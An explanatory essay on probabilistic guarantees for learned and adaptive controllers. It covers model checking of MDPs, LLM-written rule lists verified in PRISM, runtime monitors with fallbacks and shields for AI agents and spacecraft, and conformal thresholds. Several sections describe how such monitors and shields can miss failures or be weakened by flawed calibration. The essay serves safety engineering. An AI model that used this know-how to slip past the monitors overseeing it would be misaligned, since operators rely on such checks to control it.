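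### A wholesaler with four states

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The next state depends only on the present one. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the controller also picks an action in each state, and each action has its own probabilities.

Suppose the wholesaler's cash is either comfortable or tight, and the model updates once a week until the firm is either insolvent or secure, meaning it has enough cash to last the year. When cash is tight, the controller can order normally or cut its orders.

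| Present state and action | Secure | Comfortable | Tight | Insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, order normally | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Tight, order normally | 0 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Tight, cut orders | 0 | 0.15 | 0.848 | 0.002 |

Let x be the probability of eventual insolvency when cash is comfortable, and y the probability when it is tight. If the controller always orders normally, then

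x = 0.7x + 0.1y

y = 0.3x + 0.68y + 0.02

The first equation gives x = y/3. Substituting this into the second gives 0.22y = 0.02, so y = 1/11 (9.1%) and x = 1/33 (3.0%). If the controller always cuts orders when cash is tight, the same steps give y = 1/51 (2.0%) and x = 1/153 (0.65%). With α = 0.01 and a comfortable start, the firm can certify this more cautious controller but not the first.

Any other way of choosing between the two actions gives a value of x between 0.65% and 3.0%, even if the controller chooses at random, uses memory or learns from experience. This is because in a finite MDP no such strategy does worse than the worst strategy that fixes one action for each state. To get the exact figure for a particular learner, the engineer has to include its memory in the state. A demand forecast with 100 possible values can increase the number of states from four to 400, and three such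 parameters can increase it to four million.

### Why the calculation needs two bounds

Model checkers, the programs that do these calculations, usually solve large models by value iteration. They set the probability to one for insolvency and zero for every other state, then repeatedly recalculate each state from its successors. For a tight start with normal ordering, successive rounds give 2%, 3.4%, 4.3% and 5.1%, rising towards 9.1%. After k rounds, the value is the probability of insolvency within k weeks. It is therefore never too high and usually too low, so a controller that violates the guardrail can appear to satisfy it.

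It is hard to know when to stop the calculation. Suppose a state changes only once in a million weeks on average, and is then equally likely to become insolvent or secure. The probability of eventual insolvency is one half, but the first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000005. A program that stops when a round changes the result by less than 0.000001 would stop after that first round. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago and could stop far from the true value.

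Interval iteration adds a second sequence, which starts at one for every state except "secure" and decreases. The true probability lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough. With normal ordering and a comfortable start, the gap falls below 0.1 percentage points after 46 rounds. In the slow example, the gap after the first round is 0.999999, so the program continues.

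If an MDP lets the controller loop forever, the upper sequence can get stuck at one, so the program first has to merge the states in such loops. Rounding errors can also make the bounds wrong. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses both problems with machine-checked proofs. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) offers another method with guaranteed bounds, which performed comparably on a large set of benchmarks.

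### Checking rule lists before every run

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) repeat the calculation before every run. Their controllers face a family of related environments, such as buildings with different floor plans. In the main benchmark, a robot on a square grid must visit three goals in order while an obstacle patrols part of the map. Each move goes as intended 70% of the time. Otherwise the robot slips to either side with equal probability. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, avoid entering goals out of turn with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on each leg of the trip with probability at least 0.7.

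The controller is an ordered list of rules written by an LLM. The rules refer to features of a move, such as whether it brings the robot closer to the next goal or could make it slip into the obstacle's path. They contain no map coordinates, so the same list can work on a larger map. The controller applies the first rule that permits any move. If that rule permits several, the model checker PRISM assumes the robot takes the worst one.

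Before each run, a manager program builds an MDP of the new map and takes these steps:

1. It checks the current rule list and keeps it if it meets every requirement.
2. Otherwise, it checks the other lists in its library and switches to the one with the largest safety margin, provided that it passes.
3. If no list passes, it asks the LLM for a new one, which it uses and stores only if PRISM verifies it on the new map.
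4. If that also fails, it postpones the run. For problems with a single requirement, it can instead have PRISM compute a strategy for that environment alone.

A list passes only if the less favourable of PRISM's two bounds meets the threshold. Arya and colleagues describe a hypothetical map on which the current list reaches the second goal before the third with a worst-case probability of 0.793, below the threshold of 0.8. No stored list passes either, so the manager requests a new one, which reaches 0.822 and goes into use. A tester using simulation would need about 9,000 runs for an even chance of telling 0.793 from 0.8 at 95% confidence.

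When a draft fails, the LLM receives a description of the states where runs most often go wrong, the rule that applied there and the risk of each move. The feedback never includes the best move, because the LLM could then memorise answers for one map. One early draft had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the first leg. The feedback identified a cell where the rule allowed only a downward move that could slip into the obstacle, and the LLM added a condition excluding such moves. A search over small edits then improves the best drafts. On random grids, this procedure produced lists that passed on 91% of the test maps, compared with 77% when the LLM started over each time and 76% for its first drafts.

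The test maps were new to the controllers and mostly larger than the training maps. The table shows the share of test environments on which each controller passed.

| Controller | Random grids | Grids with a common layout | Pac-Man, long games | Mars rover, two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
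| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% | 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Decision trees with the same features | 57.7% | 59.7% | 0% | 33.3%, 0% |
| Decision trees with raw state variables | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 100%, 100% |

The paper's summary, "about 90%" against at most 77% for the alternatives, describes the lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 on the two kinds of grid. These percentages show how often the manager would have a usable controller, not the probability of safe behaviour, since the manager doesn't deploy a list that fails the check. In the Mars rover case, the controller's task is to make a resource-sharing program fail, so passing means finding a schedule nearly as harmful as possible.

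In Pac-Man, the probability of being caught had to stay at or below 0.56, and no controller passed in games longer than 20 steps. In 50-step games, the threshold was only 0.009 above the lowest achievable probability, so only a near-perfect controller would have passed. For 100-step games, PRISM couldn't build the full model, but it could still check the rule lists because the model restricted to their permitted actions had only 14.1 million states.

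Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. On the grids, computing a new strategy for one map took 15 to 103 times as long as a check. Generating a new list took a median of 808 seconds, longer than computing a strategy at every size the group timed, so it saves time only if the list is reused. On the grids with a common layout, it starts to save time after about nine maps of 10 × 10 or three of 14 × 14. In 36 hand-picked grid episodes, a starting library of three lists was enough for 30 or 31, depending on the library, and generating new lists raised this to 34 or 35.

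### Neural controllers

Rule lists are easy to translate into a model checker's language. A neural network that reads continuous measurements is harder to check because it has infinitely many possible inputs. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) handles this by deliberately overestimating the risk. The networks it checks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches, much like the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems.

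They first divide the input space into cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds a set of advisories that includes every one the network could give anywhere in the cell, and the calculation uses the most dangerous of them. Each advisory can lead to a few outcomes with known probabilities. One outcome may lead to several different cells, depending on where in the first cell the aircraft started, so the calculation assigns all of its probability to the worst of these. In symbols, the bound for cell c is

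P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′))

where A(c) is the set of possible advisories, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i under advisory a, and Cᵢ contains the cells that this outcome could lead to. Both maximums can only raise the result, so P(c) is an upper bound on the collision probability.

If the cells are too large, the bound is useless. In a simplified problem with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1.0. The group then split cells wherever the possible next cells, or the possible advisories, had very different risks. This reduced the bound to 0.0268 but took 12 million cells and almost two hours of computing. The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound was 0.0605 for the most dangerous state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and 0.0473 when both were flying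 level.

The bound of 0.0605 holds for every starting state at that distance in time, regardless of how often each kind of encounter occurs. It depends on the assumed dynamics, in which the aircraft accelerates against its advisory 20% of the time, so it is not an estimate of how often real aircraft would collide.

These networks do not learn in flight. The bound would also cover an updated network, but only if a new check showed that its advisories stayed within the sets already found for each cell. The computation the method needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. It was manageable for four continuous inputs, but Katz and colleagues do not expect the method to work for controllers that take camera images as input.

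### Bounding the probability without listing states

Another approach uses a nonnegative function V of the state that is at least 1 in every failure state. If the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next, whichever permitted action the controller takes, then the probability of ever failing is at most the starting value of V. A process whose expected value never rises is a supermartingale, and V is often called a barrier certificate. The reasoning is the same as for the gambler in Wald's test, who here starts with V dollars and aims to reach $1.

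Suppose that the wholesaler's cash rises by $1,000 each day with probability at least 0.55, whatever the controller has learned, and otherwise falls by $1,000. Let V = (9/11)^c, where c is the cash balance in thousands of dollars. V equals 1 when the cash runs out. If the probability of a rise is exactly 0.55, the expected value of V on the next day is

V × (0.55 × 9/11 + 0.45 × 11/9) = V

A higher probability of a rise lowers the expected value. With a starting balance of $25,000, the probability of ever running out of cash is at most (9/11)²⁵, or 0.66%. A few lines of algebra cover every possible balance and any length of run.

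V may rise slightly if the run has a fixed length. If its expected value rises by at most η per step, the probability of failure within T steps is at most V's starting value plus ηT. With η = 0.00001 and 250 days, this adds 0.25 percentage points, and the wholesaler still meets its 1% limit.

Finding V is the hard part. Setting V = 1 everywhere satisfies the conditions but gives a bound of 100%. Failing to find a better function doesn't show the controller is unsafe. Engineers can train a neural network as V, but they then have to prove the inequality for the whole state space, because checking it only at sampled points would bring back sampling error.

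### Models learned from traces

Nobody has a ready-made model of an LLM agent's behaviour, so *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning one while the agent works. The program records the agent's tool calls and converts them into moves between states that the developer has defined, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". It estimates the probability of each move from observed frequencies and regularly passes the resulting MDP to the model checker Storm. Koohestani's example is a program-repair agent that, after forming a hypothesis, searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Storm can use such figures to calculate the probability of a successful fix or the expected number of steps. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani notes that such monitoring can't prove anything about paths the agent has not taken.

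Storm's answer is exact for the learned model, but the learned probabilities are estimates. Suppose the wholesaler has recorded 500 tight weeks without an insolvency. The observed frequency is zero, so the model checker reports that insolvency is impossible. Under the zero-failure rule, the weekly probability could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. If the four-state model uses that figure and keeps the other probabilities for normal ordering, the chance of eventual insolvency from a comfortable start is 0.97%.

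A learned model also lags behind an agent that changes. If an agent made a certain mistake in 10 of its first 1,000 attempts, and a revision then raises the rate to 10%, after another 100 attempts the frequency over all 1,100 is only about 1.8%.

More data doesn't help if the model's states leave out something important. Suppose the controller places an unusually large order in 10% of years, and the biggest customer pays late in those same years, because both follow a boom in demand. The firm becomes insolvent when both happen, so the true failure rate is 10%. If the model returns to the same state after a large order as after a normal one, it treats late payment as independent of the order size and multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 to get 1%, which meets the wholesaler's limit.

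This also limits guarantees that a learned chain is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning close to the truth with high probability. If the analysis assumes that the behaviour is a Markov chain over the chosen states, the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that choice. Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard PAC theory does not directly apply to LLM agents, because each step depends on the earlier conversation. This dependence is a problem for methods that treat individual steps as independent observations, but not for methods that count whole runs.

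### Combining guarantees for separate parts

Some systems are too large for one model, so engineers certify the parts separately. If A, B and C are the events that three parts work correctly, the chain rule gives the probability that all of them do:

Pr(A and B and C) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B)

This formula is exact, but testers have to measure the later factors on runs in which the earlier parts worked. If they know only how often each part fails on its own, they can add those probabilities to get an upper bound on the chance that at least one part fails, even if the failures are related. Three parts that each fail in at most 0.3% of years would keep the wholesaler within its 1% limit. For a verified rule list on the grids, the thresholds allow the robot to miss each of three goals in 20% of runs and to hit the obstacle on each of three legs in 30%. These add up to 150%,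 so the bound doesn't guarantee that any run meets every requirement.

Bensalem and colleagues estimate the probability that a care-home robot meets three requirements. Its plan must follow instructions and policy, its surroundings must be ones it is certified for, and its movements must be safe. They assume success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Subtracting the sum of the failure probabilities from 1 shows that the robot meets all three requirements with probability at least 0.77, and multiplying the success probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.787. They then assume that plans that meet the first requirement cause fewer problems later, with conditional success probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 for the other two, and the chain rule gives 0.857.

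They also propose a tighter lower bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of parts fails together, but the result is an upper bound. If all three parts fail in the same run, the formula subtracts that run three times and adds it back three times, so it counts the run as safe. In their table, the "lower bound" is 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826 for the same failure rates.

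They mainly claim that a robot like this needs three separately certified layers, because the instructions can be checked before the robot observes its surroundings, the state of the room only afterwards, and the movement only while it happens. They accept that a single program could make all three checks in turn, but they count such a program as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their claim is therefore partly a matter of definition, although explicit boundaries make it easier to measure each factor in the chain rule.

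If any single failure causes harm, a system whose parts tend to fail together is safer than we would calculate by assuming independence, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. But if harm requires several safeguards to fail at once, assuming independence can badly underestimate the risk. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool on a file twice. If the tool misses personal data with probability p, assuming independence gives p² for two misses. But a tool that misses a name once may well miss it again, so the true probability could be p.

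Their method, published in June 2026, finds the highest violation probability consistent with the individual probabilities. In their main example, file A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. An agent redacts A using a tool that fails with probability 0.1, merges the result with B and emails it to an outside company. If the events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email only if it used the worst-case figure.

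Finding the exact worst case means solving a linear program with one variable for every combination of true and false facts, which is 64 variables for the six facts in this example and more than a billion for thirty. The group therefore solves a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that this approximation never understates the worst-case risk, though it may overstate it and so block some harmless actions.

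The individual probabilities still have to come from data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool on labelled examples and taking the Clopper-Pearson bound, which brings δ back into the certificate. They also assume that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail. This is a strong assumption for an agent that reads email from strangers, and they do not test it.

### If the model is wrong

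A small error in the model can reverse the verdict. The cautious wholesaler passed because its computed probability of insolvency was 0.65%, which assumes that a tight week with reduced orders ends in insolvency with probability 0.002. If the true value is 0.004, the result is 1.3% and the firm should not have received a certificate. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume exact models, and Katz and colleagues claim theirs only for the assumed dynamics.

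Defenders of the view can reply that testing in a simulator also relies on a model, and adds sampling error. They can also allow for uncertainty in the model. An interval model gives each transition probability a range, and the calculation assumes the worst value at every step. Suppose that in a tight week with reduced orders, the chance of insolvency is between 0.001 and 0.003 and the chance of recovery is between 0.12 and 0.18. The probability of eventual insolvency from a comfortable start is then between 0.28% and 1.2%. This range is more trustworthy than a single figure, but the wholesaler loses its certificate.

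Narrow intervals also require a lot of data. Estimating a weekly probability of 0.002 to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 7,700 weeks of tight cash, or almost 150 years of trading even if cash is always tight. The firm's own records can't supply that much data, so the range has to come from other firms, a simulator or expert judgement.

Conservative abstraction, as in the aircraft study, covers a different kind of error. It allows for everything the network might do within a cell, but it gives a higher bound and takes much longer to compute. Neither method covers events that the model leaves out. If the wholesaler's bank can withdraw its credit line and the model has no such transition, widening the intervals on the other transitions won't account for the withdrawal.

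## The view that an adapting controller must be bounded while it runs

If the wholesaler's bank withdraws its credit line in June, a certificate calculated in January is out of date, but a controller that reads the account every morning can detect the change and respond. Supporters of run-time bounds want the guarantee to be equally up to date, so they make it about the run in progress and base it on what has happened so far.

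The best argument for this view is that some controllers have to misbehave briefly to learn. If a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, a command to turn left turns the craft right. The controller can identify the fault only by giving a command and observing the wrong response, so it will point the craft the wrong way for a while before correcting itself. This controller would fail a guardrail that forbids large pointing errors, even though it would have saved the mission. Loosening the guardrail to allow for the slowest possible recovery would also let through a controller that drifts for an hour. Nobody knows before launch which fault will occur or how long the controller will need to recover.

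Damaged aircraft pose the same problem. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, notes that engineers can't verify stability against a model if the controller learns the model in flight. They could certify the controller for a stated range of damage, but he considers it almost impossible to state a useful range. For example, part of a flight surface may have come off cleanly or still be flapping.

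### Monitor, fallback and switching rule

Run-time assurance has four parts: a learned controller, a simpler fallback that engineers trust, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Engineers have to verify the fallback and the switching rule but not the learned controller, which can be any neural network and can change during the run. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes run-time assurance from a shield, which rejects or replaces individual commands, although many systems do both.

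The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, so before each action it must check whether the fallback would still work afterwards. Suppose the wholesaler's fallback is to stop buying. The firm must still pay for goods already on their way. With $30,000 in the bank, $22,000 of open orders and $6,000 of wages and rent due before the next customers pay, the fallback leaves $2,000. If the controller first orders another $5,000 of stock, the balance can fall to −$3,000, and switching to the fallback the next morning is too late.

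*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds this check into planning. At every step, the program computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action, so the fallback plan is still available after that action. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies the recovery mode and lets the deployed controller continue as long as a certified switch is still possible. It also rules out waiting for a system that has left the certified region to drift back by luck.

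### Split conformal prediction

A switching rule needs a threshold, and many recent papers set it by split conformal prediction. Suppose a team wants to know how long the spacecraft's controller takes to recover from a fault, when it does recover. With α = 0.05, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a score for each run. Here it is the number of seconds from the first large pointing error until the error is back within its limit.
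2. Collect the scores of 99 calibration runs that played no part in training the controller.
3. Calculate the rank (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, rounding up if it isn't a whole number.
4. Take the 95th smallest score, say 42 seconds, as the threshold.

The next recovery will take at most 42 seconds with probability at least 95%. The proof, which Lindemann and colleagues give in full, requires only that the 100 runs (99 old and one new) are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, whatever the shape of their distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the threshold. The method needs at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

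This 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. A team's threshold will be too short if the 99 recoveries it draws happen to be quick, and too long if they happen to be slow. The threshold's coverage is the share of all future recoveries that take no longer than the threshold. If the scores are continuous, replacing each score by its percentile in the true distribution turns the 99 scores into 99 random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the 95th smallest of these, which follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Its mean is 0.95 and its standard deviation is 0.022, so coverage of 92% or 97% would not be unusual.

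A statement with its own δ is stricter, because it limits the share of teams whose coverage falls short. The table shows the effect of using a higher rank.

| Threshold, from 99 runs | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 95% | 44.5% |
| 96th smallest | 96% | 26.5% |
| 97th smallest | 97% | 12.2% |
| 98th smallest | 98% | 3.9% |
| 99th smallest (the largest) | 99% | 0.6% |

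To claim 95% coverage with δ = 0.05, the team needs the 98th smallest score. This agrees with the binomial bound, which at these values allows one failure in 99 runs but not two. With the 95th smallest score and the same δ, the team can claim only about 91% coverage. The average guarantee is enough if the team recalibrates with fresh data before every run. If it calibrates once and installs the threshold on a hundred spacecraft, they all get the same coverage, whether that is above or below the average.

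### A deadline for recovery

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, June 2026) uses such a threshold to decide how long a shield should wait. The shield enforces nine temporal-logic rules, and Shojaei used the model checker Kind 2 to verify that its predictor is sound. The fallback is a safe hold. In the problematic version, the switch latches, so once tripped it stays tripped.

A latching switch that trips on the first breach can suppress a controller that would have recovered. When a fault turns the craft the wrong way, the pointing error can cross its limit before the controller has enough evidence to identify the fault. The shield then takes over, so the controller never gets to correct for the fault. The loss is greater for controllers that are better at recovering from severe faults.

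A recovery deadline changes the rule from "never exceed the limit" to "return within the limit before the deadline". The wholesaler's rule has the same form, since cash below $10,000 must return to that level within five days. For the recovery deadline, however, calibration runs set the number of days. The shield's rule for when to engage also accounts for the controller's adaptation.

Shojaei tested the system on Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator, with motion in six degrees of freedom. The controller estimates hidden actuator faults while it runs. Within the range of faults used in training, it recovered from 97.8% of reversed actuators and 94.4% of faults in which an actuator responds too strongly or too weakly. A standard controller that ignores faults and a reinforcement-learning controller trained from scratch both recovered from none, and the strongest classical adaptive method recovered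 from 55% of the second kind. With the recovery-deadline certificate, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

The choice of calibration runs matters because some runs never recover. If a controller recovers from 94.4% of faults, about 5.5 of 99 calibration runs will, on average, have an infinite recovery time. Five such runs are enough to make the 95th smallest score infinite, which would happen in about two out of three calibration sets. A team can avoid this by calibrating only on successful recoveries, as in the 42-second example. But the 95% guarantee then limits only how often the shield interrupts a controller that would have recovered, not how much damage a failing controller does before the shield interrupts it.

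A deadline therefore needs a second condition, that the shield switches at once if waiting longer would make it too late for the fallback to work. The wholesaler can give its controller twelve days to rebuild cash, unless the next order would make insolvency unavoidable. The 94.5% autonomy figure also has to be read alongside the share of failing runs that the shield stops in time, since a shield that never engaged would score 100% on autonomy.

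The calibrated deadline is least reliable for unfamiliar faults. For faults beyond the training range, a retrained controller recovered in only 57% to 67% of cases. Four times as much data from within the range made it worse, but a wider variety of training faults helped.

*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) makes a premature switch less damaging by certifying the conditions under which the learned controller may take over again. Its main theorem assumes that such conditions exist. If the program can't find any, it issues no certificate for returning control.

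### Forecasting the rest of the run

A team can also apply conformal prediction directly to a temporal property. Before deployment, it computes a robustness score for each whole run, which measures by how much the run satisfies φ. If the fifth lowest of 99 scores is positive, the next run satisfies φ with probability at least 95%, again averaged over calibration sets.

A predictor can forecast a run's final robustness score from what has happened so far. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* calibrates the error of this forecast. Suppose that on day 100 the wholesaler's program predicts that the lowest balance of the year will be $40,000, and that in 95 of 99 calibration years the day-100 forecast was too high by at most $25,000. The lowest balance will then be at least $15,000 with probability 95%. If the forecast were $18,000, the lower bound would be negative and the result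 would be inconclusive. Lindemann and colleagues expect such results from online verification and recommend combining it with offline verification.

The 95% applies to all years that reach day 100 taken together, not to years with a low forecast on their own. If the forecasts are mostly wrong in bad years, the monitor can meet its guarantee and still fail when the firm needs it. A guarantee for a subgroup such as low-forecast years requires more than this basic method.

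A second method predicts the balance on every remaining day, puts an interval around each prediction, and calculates the lowest robustness score consistent with all the intervals. This shows the manager which day looks dangerous. But if the team divides α = 0.05 equally among 150 days, it needs at least 2,999 calibration runs. Scoring each run by its largest error over all 150 days avoids the division, so 99 runs are enough. The same approach helps a monitor that issues a new forecast every morning, because otherwise the 5% applies to each forecast separately and false alarms accumulate over the year.

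*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal monitoring to test flights in which the aircraft's parameters are uncertain and the pilot needs a clear criterion before a violation occurs. All these methods assume that the current run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. They don't need a model of the system, but they include no procedure for responding to an alarm.

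### Shields that learn

A shield needs a model to predict what a proposed action would lead to. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have experts write the model and prove it safe beforehand, but leave some of its numbers to be measured at run time. Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point on the track.

Suppose the train is travelling at 40 metres per second and its brakes are known only to deliver at least 0.8 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2b, or 1,000 metres, so the shield prevents the train from accelerating if that would leave too little room to stop. Once measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 0.95 m/s², the distance falls to 842 metres and the train can travel 158 metres further before it has to brake. The proof covers every value of the bound, so nobody has to repeat it during the journey. Feng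 and colleagues also require that any state the shield classifies as safe remains safe when the bounds tighten.

Each measurement is noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. These chances count toward a fixed limit, and in some experiments the agent learns when to use up part of it. The proof assumes that the equations have the right form, which in this example means that actual acceleration is a linear function of commanded acceleration, with normally distributed measurement noise of known size. It also treats the unknown numbers as constants, so if the brakes overheat halfway down a mountain, the shield keeps a bound that is no longer true. In another example, the slope of the track varies with position, and the shield gradually loosens its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement.

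In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) start with a simple backup controller and a region of states in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. They use Gaussian processes to learn from experience how the state changes from one step to the next, instead of assuming the system's equations are known. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the system took that action and then ran the backup for a number of steps, and it computes an ellipsoid of uncertainty around each predicted state. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the backup's region.

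Adding up the failure probabilities allowed at each step gives the bound for the whole run. For a cart balancing a pole, the paper reports a lower bound of 0.98 on the probability of safety and attributes it to a tolerance of 0.00001 per step. But 200 steps at that tolerance would give 0.998, so the tolerance was probably 0.0001. The paper's estimate that a sampling method would need 46,000 simulations per check also fits 0.0001.

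The ellipsoids are a more serious problem. The paper sets their size from the normal distribution in one dimension, but the cart and pole have four state variables. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size contains 99.2% of the distribution, not 99.99%. The check limits the chance of crossing any one flat boundary at any one moment to 0.0001, but the shield has to work for several boundaries and many future moments.

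The measured results were better than the bound. At the end of training, the shielded controller had a safety probability of 1 on all ten tasks, averaged over five independent runs of each. Violations occurred early in training because the Gaussian processes had too little data to estimate uncertainty accurately. On the hardest task, a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot.

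The region in which the backup works is also an assumption, and establishing it requires a good deal of knowledge about the system. Goodall and Belardinelli designed the hopping robot's backup from the simulator's own dynamics, which they couldn't have done for a real robot with unknown dynamics.

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) shows that a shield may have to leave many states uncertified. For a simulated satellite, the shield could guarantee the specification from 59.6% of the states in its simplified model, while no action could guarantee it from 20.4%. Even so, none of the 1,000 simulated satellites failed with the shield, whereas without it all of them failed before completing ten orbits, usually because they ran out of power.

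Some adaptive certificates average the probability of safety over the conditions the controller considers possible, weighted by how likely it estimates each to be. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, keep a car in its lane on a road with unknown friction by requiring that this expected probability stay above a threshold. Suppose the controller assigns a 95% probability to a dry road, where the car never fails, and 5% to an icy road, where it fails in 20% of runs. The expected probability of safety is then 99%, although the actual probability is only 80% if the road is icy.

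### When the current run is different

Learning during a run doesn't by itself violate exchangeability, provided that every run starts with the same controller and an independently drawn situation. But when a method calibrates on earlier moments of the same run, the data are not exchangeable, because the controller has been learning between, say, day 10 and day 200. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for such data. Its prediction intervals fell short of their modest 60% coverage target early in the experiments but eventually reached it.

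Adaptive conformal inference drops the exchangeability assumption. It widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so the long-run share of misses approaches α for any data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives a bound for a run of T steps. With α = 0.05 and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the bound adds 20/T to the permitted share of misses. Over the wholesaler's 250 days, this adds 8 percentage points, for a total of 13% or about 32 days, before a further allowance for calibration. The theorem still requires exchangeability, because calibration runs determine the maximum width of the interval.

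A miss doesn't necessarily violate φ, because the controller may have a safety margin. But a single bad day can violate a property that must always hold, and limiting the share of bad days doesn't prevent the worst one. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers the severity of violations as well as their frequency.

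Some evidence suggests that adapting the threshold helps. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, 2026) reports fewer violations than with a fixed switching threshold in a simulated car and a second simulated environment, especially in unfamiliar situations. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses online bounds for a simulated quadcopter whose whole neural network adapts in flight. These results come from simulation, where engineers choose the disturbances. Reweighting the calibration runs can correct for a difference between them and the current run, but only if the difference is known.

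### After the monitor intervenes

An intervention changes the rest of the run. If the calibration runs used only the learned controller, they don't represent a run in which the fallback took over on day 60. The intervention also prevents anyone from finding out whether the learned controller would have recovered on day 61. A strict limit on how far the controller may depart from a tested policy reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

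The missing outcomes can distort later calibrations. Suppose the wholesaler sets its first deadline so that 95% of recoveries meet it, then recalibrates every year using only the recoveries it has observed. The slowest 5% are missing because the fallback interrupted them, so the new deadline covers 95% of the remaining 95%, or about 90% of all recoveries. After ten recalibrations, the deadline covers only 57%, and the fallback interrupts 43% of the recoveries that would have succeeded, even though each year's calculation looks correct. The wholesaler can prevent this by calibrating in simulation with the switch turned off, or by counting every interrupted run as slower than the deadline.

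The fallback can fail too. A wholesaler that stops buying will eventually have nothing to sell, and a spacecraft in safe hold may point its solar panels away from the sun. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* describes how to check fallbacks at run time when engineers can't verify them in advance, as with neural networks. This widens the choice of fallback, but the check still depends on correctly predicting what the fallback will do.

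Testers also have to start the fallback from the states in which it takes over, which are worse than its usual starting states. Suppose the monitor hands over control in 10% of years and the fallback fails in 5% of those handovers. These failures alone make the firm insolvent in 0.5% of years, half of what α = 0.01 allows. Showing with 95% confidence that the fallback fails in at most 5% of handovers takes 59 handovers without a failure, or about 590 simulated years.

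A supporter of the sampling view would object that 299 clean years with the learned controller, monitor and fallback running together certify α = 0.01 directly, and that this test covers the cases in which the monitor reacts too late. As long as each year starts afresh, the combined system is itself a frozen controller. This is a good objection to conformal monitors, which already rely on sampled runs. It is weaker against a fallback that engineers have proved safe for every disturbance up to a stated size, because that proof doesn't depend on how often each disturbance occurs in D.

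## The view that every revision needs its own test

When 299 clean years certify a learned controller together with its monitor and fallback, the certification covers only that combination. A revision produces a different controller, which on this view the firm must treat as untested, however small the edit.

Supporters of this view want evidence about the new controller itself because the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. In the four-state model, the cautious wholesaler cuts its orders when cash is tight and eventually becomes insolvent with probability 0.65%. Without that one rule, the probability is 3.0%, three times the limit of α = 0.01.

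### Agents that check themselves after every change

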